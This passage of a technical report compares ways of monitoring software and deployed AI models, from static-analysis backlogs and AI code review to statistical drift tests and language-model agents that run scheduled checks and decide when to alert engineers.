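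But an attacker can use a security hole whatever its age. Over six months, Zoncolan's comments on changes prevented 211 severe security problems from entering Facebook's code. Its analysis of the whole code base found another 122, or 37% of the total, that comments on changes alone would have missed. Some of these 122 may have been new, because only about a third of Zoncolan's fault categories were switched on for code review, and new faults in the other categories could reach the main code without a comment.

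The backlog also grows when developers ignore Infer's comments. Once a change joins the main code, Infer compares later changes with a version that already contains its faults, so by default it never reports those faults again. With a fix rate of 70%, up to 30 of every 100 reported faults could join the backlog this way, though some of those are false alarms.

Facebook handled the backlog separately from code review. It continued to run Infer on the main code to keep track of existing faults, which developers worked on in "fixathons" and other periodic campaigns. Security engineers searched Zoncolan's full list of findings by project or type of fault. When they confirmed a problem, they assigned a task to the team responsible, with advice on how to fix it. When they thought of a new kind of security fault, they first searched the existing code for it, which gave old faults at least one chance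 of reaching someone. They later added the check to code review if its results were accurate enough.

Without such an effort, old faults may disappear mainly because the code around them does. Of the 1,278 warnings that Li and Yang confirmed had disappeared, only 138 (11%) did so because developers fixed the fault. The rest disappeared for other reasons, such as someone deleting the code. The projects' developers may never have seen these warnings, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would respond to a list. It does suggest that faults nobody sees seldom get fixed. ESLint's advice is to deal with the violations in the baseline file "at your own pace", and the file has no dates. A team could give each entry an expiry date, as a control room does when an operator shelves an alarm.

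### AI reviewers and successive versions of a change

Developers often revise a change several times before it joins the main code, so an automatic reviewer needs a rule for comments it has already made. AI reviewers are now common, and 93% of developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues had seen comments from an AI review bot on changes they were reviewing. An AI reviewer may word the same comment differently each time, so a fingerprint based on the text can fail to match the repeats. Another language model can judge whether two comments express the same concern, as was done to build the benchmark *AACR-Bench* (2026).

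The reviewer also has to know whether the author has dealt with a comment. Of 996 developers who described how they use AI in their own reviews, 34% used it to check this. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example of how such a check can fail. A reviewer notices that a program accepts a quantity of −3, although it should reject zero and negative numbers.

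| Version | Change | Fault still present? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The author reformats the line | Yes |
| 2 | The program rejects negative numbers but accepts zero | Yes, in part |
| 3 | A separate function rejects both | No |
| 4 | An edit to that function lets zero through again | Yes |

A tool that marks a comment as resolved when someone edits the line stops reporting the fault at version 1. One that retests only the reviewer's example of −3 stops reporting it at version 2. One that stops checking after the first real repair doesn't report the fault when it returns at version 4.

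Alenezi measured these errors with 441 faults in artificial program histories. Treating an edited line as a repair was wrong in 72.9% of cases where the fault remained, and stopping after the first success caught no relapses. His alternative keeps a set of tests for each comment and reruns them when any code they depend on changes. It caught 80% of relapses and gave the same answers as rerunning every test on every version, with 34% fewer test runs. The programs were also small, so these figures show how each rule can fail but not how often real review tools make such mistakes.

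Some AI reviewers also withhold comments from developers. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a system at the company GA technologies in which several AI agents examine a change and propose comments. Kleene merges duplicates and withholds any comment that an agent withdraws, but it keeps a record of the withdrawn comments, so someone could later check whether any described a real fault.

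## Statistical monitors that alarm only on harmful change

A code analyser lists faults, but the quality of a deployed AI model is usually measured as a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are wrong. Rates vary by chance from week to week, so a monitor has to test whether a rise in errors is real and whether it is large enough to matter.

Measuring a model's errors requires *labels*, the correct answers used to check its output. Labels are often late or missing. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), people therefore often monitor the model's input data instead, although a change in the inputs doesn't show how it affects the model.

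### Shifts that do no harm

Suppose half the questions to the company's help-desk chatbot are about deliveries. The chatbot answers 95% of those correctly and 85% of the others, or 90% overall. If deliveries come to make up 80% of the questions, its accuracy rises to 93%. If they drop to 20%, its accuracy falls to 87%. The share of delivery questions changes by 30 percentage points in both cases, so a monitor that checks only the questions would send the same alert for an improvement as for a decline.

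In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of monitor raises an alarm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation, and gave them to two published models that look for signs of disease. A monitor that tracked the numbers each model computes before reaching an answer raised an alarm in 97% of cases, while one that tracked the models' outputs did so in 52%.

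Some of those changes did make the models worse, so the researchers also made six that couldn't. These shifted the internal numbers only in directions that have no effect on the model's last layer, so every output stayed the same. The internal monitor raised an alarm for all six, and the output monitor for none. On the main measure of quality, the internal monitor's readings predicted the damage from an altered image no better than assuming the average damage every time, though they did best on two other measures.

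Monitoring many inputs separately adds false alarms. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested 22 inputs of a mental-health model at every step of a simulation. Chance alone pushed some past the alarm limit before anything had changed, and the alerts were unrelated to the size of the later drift.

### Testing for a rise in error

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes an alternative test that ignores the inputs and raises an alarm only when the model's error exceeds its level at deployment by more than a stated tolerance. This is a deterioration-only alert with a fixed baseline and a deadband, and it also allows for chance variation.

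Let *R*₀ be the model's true error rate at deployment, *R*(*t*) its average error rate over all cases from deployment up to check *t*, and ε the tolerance. The hypothesis that nothing harmful has happened is

*R*(*t*) ≤ *R*₀ + ε at every check *t*

Nobody knows either rate exactly. The monitor therefore calculates an upper bound *U* on *R*₀, from labelled cases collected before deployment, and a lower bound *L*(*t*) on *R*(*t*), which it updates as new labels arrive. It raises an alarm when

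*L*(*t*) > *U* + ε

The monitor alarms when even a favourable reading of the new data is worse than an unfavourable reading of the old data by more than the tolerance.

If the hypothesis is true and both bounds are correct, then *L*(*t*) ≤ *R*(*t*) ≤ *R*₀ + ε ≤ *U* + ε, so there is no alarm. A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the bounds is wrong. If each has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

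An ordinary confidence bound would break this guarantee because its 2.5% chance of error applies to a single check. A monitor that ran a separate test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). The test needs a *time-uniform* bound, for which 2.5% is the chance of being wrong at even one check, however many there are.

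One way to construct such a bound is to use betting. Suppose a gambler starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never borrows. The chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at $40 would end up with more than $1 on average, which fair bets don't allow. The monitor makes imaginary bets that the model's error rate is above some value, say 15%. If the rate is 15% or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the monitor's total ever reaches 40 times its starting amount is at most 2.5%. If the total reaches that level, the monitor rules out 15% and raises its lower bound. The 2.5% limit holds however long the monitor runs, so checking every hour instead of every month doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm.

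The betting bound assumes that the error rate stays constant after deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas use another time-uniform bound when the rate may drift. Neither bound requires assumptions about the kind of shift.

They tried the test on a model that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the distortions they applied, only moving the digit within the image consistently triggered an alarm, although a person would arguably find that one the least harmful.

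### A slow decline with numbers

Suppose staff check 10,000 of the chatbot's answers before it goes into service and find that 10% are wrong. The company tolerates a rise of five points and accepts a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, split equally between the two bounds. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the upper bound:

*U* = 0.10 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 10,000)) = 11.36%

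The monitor will therefore raise an alarm when the lower bound passes 16.36%.

Once the chatbot is in service, staff check 1,000 randomly chosen answers a week. A simple way to get a time-uniform bound is to divide the 2.5% among the checks, giving week *t* a share proportional to 1/*t*². These shares never add up to more than 2.5%, even if the checks go on forever. The lower bound is then

*L*(*t*) = average error so far − √((4.19 + 2 ln *t*) / (2,000 *t*))

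Now let the error rate rise by half a point a week. The table leaves out chance variation in the weekly samples.

| Week | Error that week | Average since deployment | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| 11 | 15.5% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| 20 | 20.0% | 15.25% | 13.7% |
| 29 | 24.5% | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| 30 | 25.0% | 17.75% | 16.4% (alarm) |

The weekly rise is smaller than the chance variation of about one point in a sample of 1,000, so comparing each week with the last would reveal little. Like the CUSUM, this test catches the decline because its reference, *U*, stays fixed. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that in tests for any change, by contrast, the evidence of a shift can weaken over time as the shifted data become the "new normal".

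However, the alarm is late. The weekly error passes 15% in week 11, but the average since deployment doesn't pass it until week 20, and the monitor needs another ten weeks to rule out chance. By then a quarter of the answers are wrong. A better bound would shorten those ten weeks. Dividing the 2.5% among the checks wastes data because it ignores the overlap between successive averages, and Hoeffding's formula allows for more variation than a 10% error rate produces. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, bounds that adapt to the observed variation needed fewer cases to detect the same rise.

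### Averaging over a long good record

A better bound does not reduce the delay caused by averaging, which grows the longer the model has worked well. If the chatbot's error jumps to 20% on the first day, the monitor in the example raises an alarm in week 3. If the chatbot works well for a year before its error makes the same jump, the average takes another 53 weeks to pass 15%, and the alarm comes 122 weeks after the jump.

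The remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every check and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. A test that starts just after the jump doesn't average in the good year before it. But with so many tests running, a false alarm will happen eventually, so the method can only guarantee a minimum average time before one. If each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, that minimum is 1/δ checks. With δ = 0.1%, the chatbot's monitor would run for an average of at least 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, before a false alarm, and it would catch the late jump in seven weeks.

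### WATCH and the price of ignoring shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts a test for any change so that harmless changes don't trigger it. The system runs two monitors. The first tracks only the inputs, and when it detects a shift, it doesn't alert anyone but causes the second to give more weight to earlier labelled cases that resemble the new inputs. The second monitor then tests whether the model's new errors match what the reweighted cases would predict. For a model that predicts sepsis, an influx of young adults would probably cause no alarm, because the earlier data include many of them and their risk is easy to predict. A much older patient population than before, or a new microbe that is especially severe in children, should cause one.

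In a test on medical-spending data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs after 500 cases without reducing the reliability of the predictions. A standard test for change raised an alarm, but WATCH adapted to the shift and did not. On photographs, WATCH raised an alarm for a severe change in brightness but not for a slight one.

The table shows how fast the methods detect a harmful change, in which the same inputs start to have different correct answers. It gives the average number of cases from the change to the alarm. In the first two columns of results, each method has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. In the last two, where the methods use restarts, false alarms are at least 20,000 cases apart on average.

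| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, with restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times as fast as the older method in the first comparison, but most of that advantage disappears when both methods use restarts. With restarts, however, the older method's computing time grows with the square of the number of cases.

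WATCH also answers a slightly different question. It has no tolerance, so with enough data it could raise an alarm over a rise in error too small to matter. It could even do so when predictions improve, because its bets cover errors that are unusually small as well as unusually large. In this report's terms, it is a change-based alert that makes allowances for the inputs. A team that can say how much extra error it will accept is better served by the test with a stated tolerance. (Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory, which had left out a necessary assumption, but they say that the experiments are unaffected.)

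### When labels are late or missing

Both methods need labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives typical delays of several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions. The tests remain valid when labels arrive late, but every alarm is delayed by at least as long as the labels are. In the mental-health simulation, a monitor with instant labels raised an alarm soon after the model began to deteriorate. With realistic delays of months to years, it never raised one before the simulation ended.

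If a few labels are available quickly, a second model can supply provisional ones for the remaining cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the true labels to correct the second model's bias. Suppose a language model judges 8% of 1,500 chatbot answers to be wrong. Staff check another 100 answers and find 14% wrong, but the language model judges only 9% of the same 100 to be wrong. Its rate there is five percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 8 + 5 = 13%. This estimate is right on average even if the language model judges poorly, and it varies less than one based on the 100 checked answers alone if the model judges well.

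Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one true label and 15 provisional ones at each step. They allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. From step 200 they added questions the model couldn't answer, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for one that used only the true labels. This modestly shortened the delay, from 250 steps to 220. The choice of second model made a larger difference. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest and at step 450 with the strongest.

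*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that needs no new labels. A second model is trained on old labelled cases to flag inputs on which the first model is likely to make large errors, and the monitor tracks how many new inputs the second model flags. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if wrongly flagged cases don't become more common after deployment, which nobody can verify without new labels.

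In experiments with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues also tested it on US census data, training a model to predict income in each state and then applying it to the other states and later years. There the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. Any rise in error counted as harmful, though, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial.

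Another approach is to raise an alarm only when there are two signs of trouble. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies models that make predictions from tables of data, and starts with a test for any shift in the inputs. This test alone raised false alarms on 50% of harmless shifts. Also requiring a drop in the model's confidence cut that to 17%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. Because the second condition can only remove alarms, it can't recover a harmful shift that the first test missed.

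No method of this kind can detect every harmful change. If the company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, customers may ask the same questions as before and the chatbot may give the same answers with the same confidence, but its answers about refunds will now be wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that performance estimates based on a model's confidence are typically too high after such a change. If staff checked even a small sample of answers each week, the monitor would have a chance to detect the problem.

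Monitoring inputs still helps find the cause of a problem, and sometimes helps find the problem early. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, uses to predict which patients will need hospital care. In March 2023 a laboratory changed the kit for one of the blood tests the model uses. The input monitor detected a shift in that test's results by the middle of the year, and the results continued to drift for 18 months after the change. Someone who knows that the kit has changed can correct the values without waiting to see who ends up in hospital. This kind of alert could go to the engineers as a task for the next working day, and urgent alarms could be reserved for a rise in the model's error.

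### A clinical model over one year

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few evaluations that report how often a monitor of a working clinical model raised an alarm. The model predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive. It ran on 3,035 emergency visits at an Amsterdam hospital group from October 2021 to September 2022, and doctors did not see its predictions.

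The researchers plotted three measures of the model's performance each month on control charts, which flag values outside the range of ordinary variation. None of the three triggered an alarm. The share of patients admitted to hospital went out of range, probably in part because COVID-19 rules and treatment were changing. An alert on that change would have sent someone to investigate a model that was apparently working as well as before.

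The charts could easily have missed a moderate decline, though. An average month had about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, and the monthly AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without triggering an alarm. The limits also came from the same year's data, so a model that performed badly all year would have stayed within them. Schinkel and colleagues could rule out year-long poor performance only by comparing the year's average AUC of 0.78 with the 0.75 to 0.81 found in earlier studies.

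### Models that were poor from the start

The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas has a similar limitation. If 40% of the chatbot's answers are wrong at launch, a rise to 44% is within the tolerance, so the monitor correctly raises no alarm. Zhang and colleagues explicitly state the underlying assumption that the model was known to perform satisfactorily under the original conditions.

That assumption can fail even for models that specialists have published and tested. Badea and colleagues had decided in advance that their two X-ray models should each reach an average AUC of 0.75 on the new images, and neither did. They still used both models to study monitoring methods, but did not claim that either was fit for clinical use. A monitor that used these models' performance as its reference would have treated the shortfall as normal.

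The remedy is to add an absolute standard to the relative one. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their test works equally well with a fixed limit, such as an accuracy of 80%. In the chatbot example, the monitor would raise an alarm when the lower bound on the error passed 20%. With 40% of answers wrong, the bound would be about 35% after the first week, so the alarm would come at once. But the absence of an alarm means only that the evidence of a problem isn't yet strong. Before deployment, the company should instead require the upper bound on the error to be below 20%, so that a small sample counts against the chatbot.

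An absolute standard also limits the damage when people reset the reference. Suppose the company replaces the chatbot five times, and each time the error rate rises by four points and the company takes the new rate as the baseline. The error rate goes from 10% to 30% without triggering the relative test.

Both standards can still miss a failure that affects few people. If 5% of the questions are in Spanish and the error rate on those rises from 10% to 60%, the overall rate rises by only 2.5 points. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a rule for a cancer-care model that covers this case. The model can stay in use only if its AUC remains within 0.10 of its originally validated level, overall and for each demographic or clinical group. Because this rule is also relative, on its own it would let a model validated at 0.65 fall to 0.55,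 barely better than guessing.

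## Language-model agents that check on a schedule

The monitors in the last section apply a formula to numbers. The agent that checks the company's web server instead uses a language model to read the results of each check and write a report in ordinary language. Often a model also decides whether anyone should receive the report. The agent can therefore look for problems that are hard to express as a number, such as an unusual message in a log. But the rule for what counts as worse may be only a sentence of instructions, which the model has to interpret again at every check.

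Several products call such a scheduled check a *heartbeat*. In older engineering usage, which *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) still follows, a heartbeat is a watchdog signal. The newer kind can't serve as one because it usually sends nothing when all is well, so silence doesn't show whether the agent is still running.

### Three documented designs

Lens Agents check servers and cloud services every eight hours by default. They follow instructions that the user writes in plain language, such as to report any certificate that expires within 14 days. According to Lens' *Heartbeat Monitoring*, each report then goes through three steps:

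1. If the report is empty, the software delivers nothing.
2. If the report matches the last delivered one character for character, and that delivery was less than 24 hours ago, the software suppresses it.
3. Otherwise a small, fast language model, Claude Haiku, compares the report with the last delivered alert and answers DELIVER or SUPPRESS.

If the small model fails to answer, the software delivers the report, because Lens prefers a duplicate to a missed alert. Users can't switch these steps off, but the software records every check, including those whose reports it suppressed. Lens' *Heartbeat*, which describes the company's Prism agents, specifies that in the third step the small model should deliver a new issue, a significant change or useful information that the user hasn't seen. It should suppress a repeat of the last alert, "a minor variation" or a general all-clear.

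OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves more of the decision to the agent. Every 30 minutes by default, the agent reads a checklist and replies HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The software drops any reply that starts or ends with that marker and contains no more than 300 other characters. Delivery to outside channels such as WhatsApp is off by default, so users get no alerts there unless they change that setting.

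OpenClaw's agent normally runs its checks within its main conversation, where it can see earlier messages. An optional setting starts each check in a fresh session with no history. This cuts the text that the model has to process from about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) to between 2,000 and 5,000. *How OpenClaw Works #2*, a blog post based on the program's source code, describes two further features. The software drops a reply that is identical to the last one sent within 24 hours, and it deletes checks that found nothing from the conversation. (According to OpenClaw, the stored transcript can still contain those checks, so versions may differ.)

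Anthropic's Claude Tag, now in public beta, works inside Slack and carries out standing requests. Anthropic's *Watch monitors and alerts* suggests two such requests. The first tells Claude to check an alerting dashboard every two hours "against its last state" and, for anything new, to post its start time, what changed around then and what to look at first. The second asks for a post at seven every morning with one line per service, giving either "green" or what is off "and since when". The first request is change-based and the second is state-based, so a team that uses both has something like a control room's horn, which sounds for new alarms, and its alarm list, which shows the active ones.

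### Three problems traced through each design

The table shows how these designs handle three problems when a check runs every two hours. The first is an expired certificate that the engineer leaves alone for a week. The second is the chatbot whose score falls by 0.4 points at each check. The third is an eleventh fault that appears after the agent's report has listed the same ten known faults for days. "Documented" marks what the published rules or requests call for. "Inferred" marks a result that also depends on a model's behaviour or on details the documentation doesn't specify.

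| Problem | Lens Agents | OpenClaw, with delivery switched on | Claude Tag, with both requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing fault | One alert, then silence (inferred) | Anything from one alert to 84 (inferred) | One post, then a line every morning (documented) |
| Slow decline | An alert when the score is far enough from the last delivered one (inferred) | An alert only if the checklist sets a limit or the agent has kept an earlier score (inferred) | Nothing until the service counts as "off", then a line every morning (inferred) |
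| New fault in an unchanged report | Passes the exact match (documented), then depends on the small model (inferred) | Dropped if the reply is short and includes the marker (documented) | A post about the new fault (documented), but perhaps the same morning line (inferred) |

Lens probably won't send a daily reminder of the standing fault, despite the 24-hour limit in its second step. After 24 hours, exact matching no longer stops an identical report, but the report then goes to the small model, which is supposed to suppress repeats. So an engineer who missed the first alert may hear nothing more about the fault all week.

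As the blog post describes it, OpenClaw has no second model to supplement the exact match, so an identical reply goes out again about once a day. If the agent keeps no history and words its reply differently each time, the engineer gets all 84 messages. Claude Tag's morning line is the only deliberate reminder in the three designs. It also gives the fault's start date, which helps an engineer returning from leave tell an old fault from one that began overnight.

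For the slow decline, the reference point matters most. Lens compares each report with the last delivered alert, so small losses add up, but no rule defines how large the total drop must be to trigger another alert. Suppose the user has asked for a report whenever the score is below 80. The first alert goes out at 79.8, and the next report, at 79.4, is clearly a minor variation. The small model then has to classify scores such as 77, 74 or 70 as minor or not without a set threshold.

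If each check starts in a fresh session, OpenClaw's agent can't see any earlier score unless it has written one to a file. If the agent keeps its conversation and the software deletes checks that reported nothing, the most recent score it can see is the last one it reported. The deletion is meant to save space, but it also leaves the agent with the best reference for detecting a slow decline.

Claude Tag's two-hourly request could miss the decline if "last state" means the previous check. An alerting dashboard may also show only active alerts, so the decline would appear only when the score crossed another monitor's limit. The morning line shows how long a problem has lasted but not how severe it is, so it would read "off since Thursday" whether the score was 79 or 55. A team could fix this by asking for the current score and the score at launch in each line.

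Other products compare against longer averages. Microsoft's *Scheduled Tasks* describes an agent for the Azure cloud service that can compare error rates with last week's average, or spending with the average of the past seven days. Microsoft claims that the agent notices when an error rate is rising by 15% each day, before the rate reaches an alert limit, but offers no measurements.

Comparing each score with a seven-day average would catch the chatbot's decline. With 84 checks a week, the average of the previous week's scores is 17 points above the current score (0.4 points per check × 42.5 checks). But if the score fell only a tenth as fast, the gap would never exceed 1.7 points, and a monitor with a five-point margin would send no alerts while the chatbot lost 43 points in 90 days.

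The eleventh fault changes the text of the report, so an exact-match check never filters it out. Lens's small model then has to compare two long reports that differ in one line. Its guidance supports either decision, because the line is a new issue but the report as a whole is a minor variation. OpenClaw uses a cruder rule based on length. Suppose the agent replies, "No change since this morning, except that the payment server's certificate has also expired. HEARTBEAT_OK". The text before the marker has 92 characters, so the software drops the reply. OpenClaw instructs agents to leave the marker out of alerts, but the rule is safe only if they always do. In Claude Tag, the two-hourly request should report the new fault, but the morning line may not change if the fault affects a service that is already off.

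Lens's design has another gap when a fault clears and returns. Suppose a program crashes at noon, recovers, and crashes again at six, and the agent writes the same report both times. Because the second report matches one delivered less than 24 hours earlier, the software suppresses it before it reaches the small model.

### Changing words, lost memory and inconsistent judgement

Exact matching removes few repeats when a language model writes the reports, because the model can describe the same fault in many ways. A single changed detail also prevents a match, as with "expired 14 hours ago" and "expired 16 hours ago". Code analysers avoid this with fingerprints that leave such details out. An agent could do the same by recording each fault in fixed fields, such as the system, the type of fault and the start time. Lens's small model can recognise a reworded report without such fields, but it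 can also make mistakes.

A monitor that loses its memory reports old problems as new. According to *How OpenClaw Works #2*, a restart erases OpenClaw's record of its last reply, which at worst causes one duplicate. Starting a fresh session for every check loses much more, and the monitor can't tell the engineer how long a fault has lasted. Lens's small model compares each report with only the last alert. If Monday's alert is about a certificate and Tuesday's is about a disk, a report on Wednesday about the same certificate doesn't match Tuesday's alert and may be sent as a new problem.

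Keeping everything can also make an agent worse at acting on what it has stored. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, cites TriggerBench, a test of whether an agent acts on a stored condition without a reminder. Performance fell severely as the model was given more text.

An agent can also stop checking without anyone noticing. Lens stops the checks after five failures in a row and notifies the user. But when the organisation has reached its spending limit, Lens skips checks and doesn't count them as failures, so the agent could miss many checks without triggering that notice.

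Inconsistent judgement is harder to detect than lost memory. The rule *s* > *r* always gives the same answer for the same two numbers, but a language model may treat a fall from 80 to 76 as minor at one check and significant at another, perhaps because the wording has changed or the report contains more items. Nobody can tell from a single suppressed report whether the model would have made the same decision an hour later.

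One remedy is to have the model read the evidence and leave the decision to ordinary code. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A model estimates the probability of an event, such as an error message appearing, and fixed thresholds determine whether to interrupt the agent. *REGAL* (2026), a design for monitoring company systems, also uses code to calculate the measures and track the state of each alert. A repeated update should then not trigger a second notification, and a restart should not lose a change. For the web server, the model could find the expired certificates, and code could count them and compare the count with the last one reported.

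A threshold makes the risk of a miss easier to calculate, but the calculation shows how difficult rare faults are. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) gives a bound for systems that call a language model only when a score exceeds a threshold θ. The score estimates the probability that an event is critical. Suppose the true probability is never more than ε above the estimate. Then at most a share θ + ε of the events that the system ignores are critical, so the critical events it ignores make up at most θ + ε of all events. If a share *p* of all events are critical, the share of critical events that the system misses is at most

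(θ + ε) / *p*

If one check in 100 finds a critical fault, θ + ε must be at most 0.001 to guarantee that the monitor misses no more than 10% of critical faults. The estimates could then be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.01, the bound on the miss rate is 100% even if the estimates are perfect, so it guarantees nothing. The true miss rate may be far lower, but a company would have to test the monitor to find out. A model that answers only DELIVER or SUPPRESS gives no probability to check.

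### AlertGuardian, which treats persistent alerts as noise

*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from real use. It describes a tool that deliberately filters out many standing conditions, used at a large internet company with more than 200 separate systems, most of which produced at least 200 alerts a minute. Some systems produced tens of thousands of alerts a day without a single failure. Many of these alerts were persistent, meaning they stayed active whether or not anything was wrong, typically because someone had set a limit too low.

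To find such alerts, Yu and colleagues add an imaginary alert that goes off every minute. A small model learns which alerts tend to occur together, and the software removes any alert that resembles the imaginary one closely enough. A language model would be too slow and expensive for this step, so it handles only the alerts that remain in each one-minute window, using company documents and records of past incidents. If it classifies the alerts as needing an engineer's action, it writes a summary with a probable cause and a solution. Otherwise the system sends no notification.

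On one of the company's gaming platforms, the first step reduced alerts from about 300,000 to 15,000 a day. The average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21 after the company introduced the system. Recovery time reflects how quickly people respond, which few evaluations of AI monitors measure. But there was no comparison group, and several of the researchers work for the company. The causes and solutions suggested by the system may also have shortened recovery time more than the reduction in alerts did.

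Even 15,000 alerts a day is about 100 times the rate that is very likely to be acceptable in a control room under IEC 62682. The language model combines alerts into summaries, but one summary a minute would still be 1,440 a day. Yu and colleagues don't report how many summaries the engineers received.

They do measure missed alerts, using past incident reports to identify which alerts were critical. The filter had an F1 score of 0.92, which combines the share of kept alerts that were critical with the share of critical alerts that were kept. To score that high, the filter must have kept at least 85% of the critical alerts, so it discarded at most about 15%, not counting any failure that nobody reported.

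Yu and colleagues give no separate result for persistent alerts whose underlying problem was getting worse. The filter would probably handle these badly, because it uses an alert's frequency and its labels, such as the rule name, but apparently not how far the reading is past its limit. It also replaces the identifiers of individual program instances with a general label, so if an alert has been active on one instance for months, the filter could remove the same alert when it first appears on another.

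In a test on data from one platform, the language model judged whether anyone needed to act. It was right 98.5% of the time with the company's documents and 86.5% of the time without them. High accuracy can still hide misses, because if only 2% of cases needed action, a model that never raised an alert would be right 98% of the time.

AlertGuardian also suggests changes to the company's alert rules, and engineers accepted 375 of 1,174 suggestions. They accepted 81% of the suggestions to merge duplicate rules but only 11% of those to restrict an alert by time, for example by ignoring a daily spike. The engineers evidently trusted the model much more to recognise duplicates than to decide when to ignore an alert.

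### Whether agents can keep watching

In October 2025, Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* described how agents with monitoring tasks tended either to give up after a few attempts or to check so often that they filled their context windows. Its remedy, SentinelStep, repeats a set of actions at an adjustable interval until a condition is met. It saves the agent's state after the first check and starts every later check from that state, so the first check can serve as a fixed baseline.

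SentinelStep raised the success rate from 5.6% to 33.3% on one-hour tasks and from 5.6% to 38.9% on two-hour tasks, though most still failed. These percentages are consistent with 1, 6 and 7 successes in 18 attempts, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The same research group later built a larger test, *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 100 monitoring tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service and a stock-trading site. Each task lasted up to ten minutes by default. In 20 of the tasks, the event the agent was watching for never happened, so the agent succeeded only if it was still watching at the end.

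The other 80 tasks had either an absolute or a relative target. An absolute task might be to tell the user when a post reaches 100 likes. The relative version is to tell the user when it gets 100 *more* likes, so the agent has to remember the starting number. Each model used either a "sleep" tool, which paused the agent for a set time, or a "wait for" tool, which monitored the page and resumed the agent when a condition appeared to hold.

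| Model and tool | All tasks | Event never happens | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait for | 75% | 95% | 64% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 68% | 70% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, wait for | 48% | 95% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 46% | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, wait for | 48% | 95% | 45% | 28% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 49% | 95% | 48% | 28% |

The two weaker models did much worse on relative tasks in three of their four tests, which suggests that they often lost track of the starting value. This matters for scheduled agents because Lens and OpenClaw suggest saving money by running routine checks on a cheaper model. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on relative tasks, but the two sets contained different tasks, about 40 each, so small differences mean little. Newer models may do better.

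With the sleep tool, GPT-5.4 failed six of the 20 tasks in which nothing happened. In some cases it stopped monitoring even though it had recognised that the event hadn't occurred. When Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, its success rate fell to 56% with sleep and 69% with "wait for". The median cost per task was $4.65 with sleep, compared with $0.48 with "wait for", because the agent slept for only a few seconds at a time.

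Every second, the "wait for" tool compares the page with its starting version and shows the model only changes that the model hasn't already considered. If the model wrongly decides that a change doesn't meet the condition, the tool won't show it that change again, so the effect is similar to a missed message. If the agent later restarts the tool, the missed change becomes part of the new starting version. This may help explain why "wait for" was slightly more likely than sleep to miss events in the longer tasks.

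SentinelBench measures whether an agent notices an event. Each task ends with the agent's first report, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent would report the same problem again or notice that it had got worse. The conditions are mostly objective and lasting, such as a number of stars or a message that stays in an inbox. Maldaner and colleagues suggest adding brief events and vaguer conditions, such as "urgent" bug reports.

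### Tests of when to notify people

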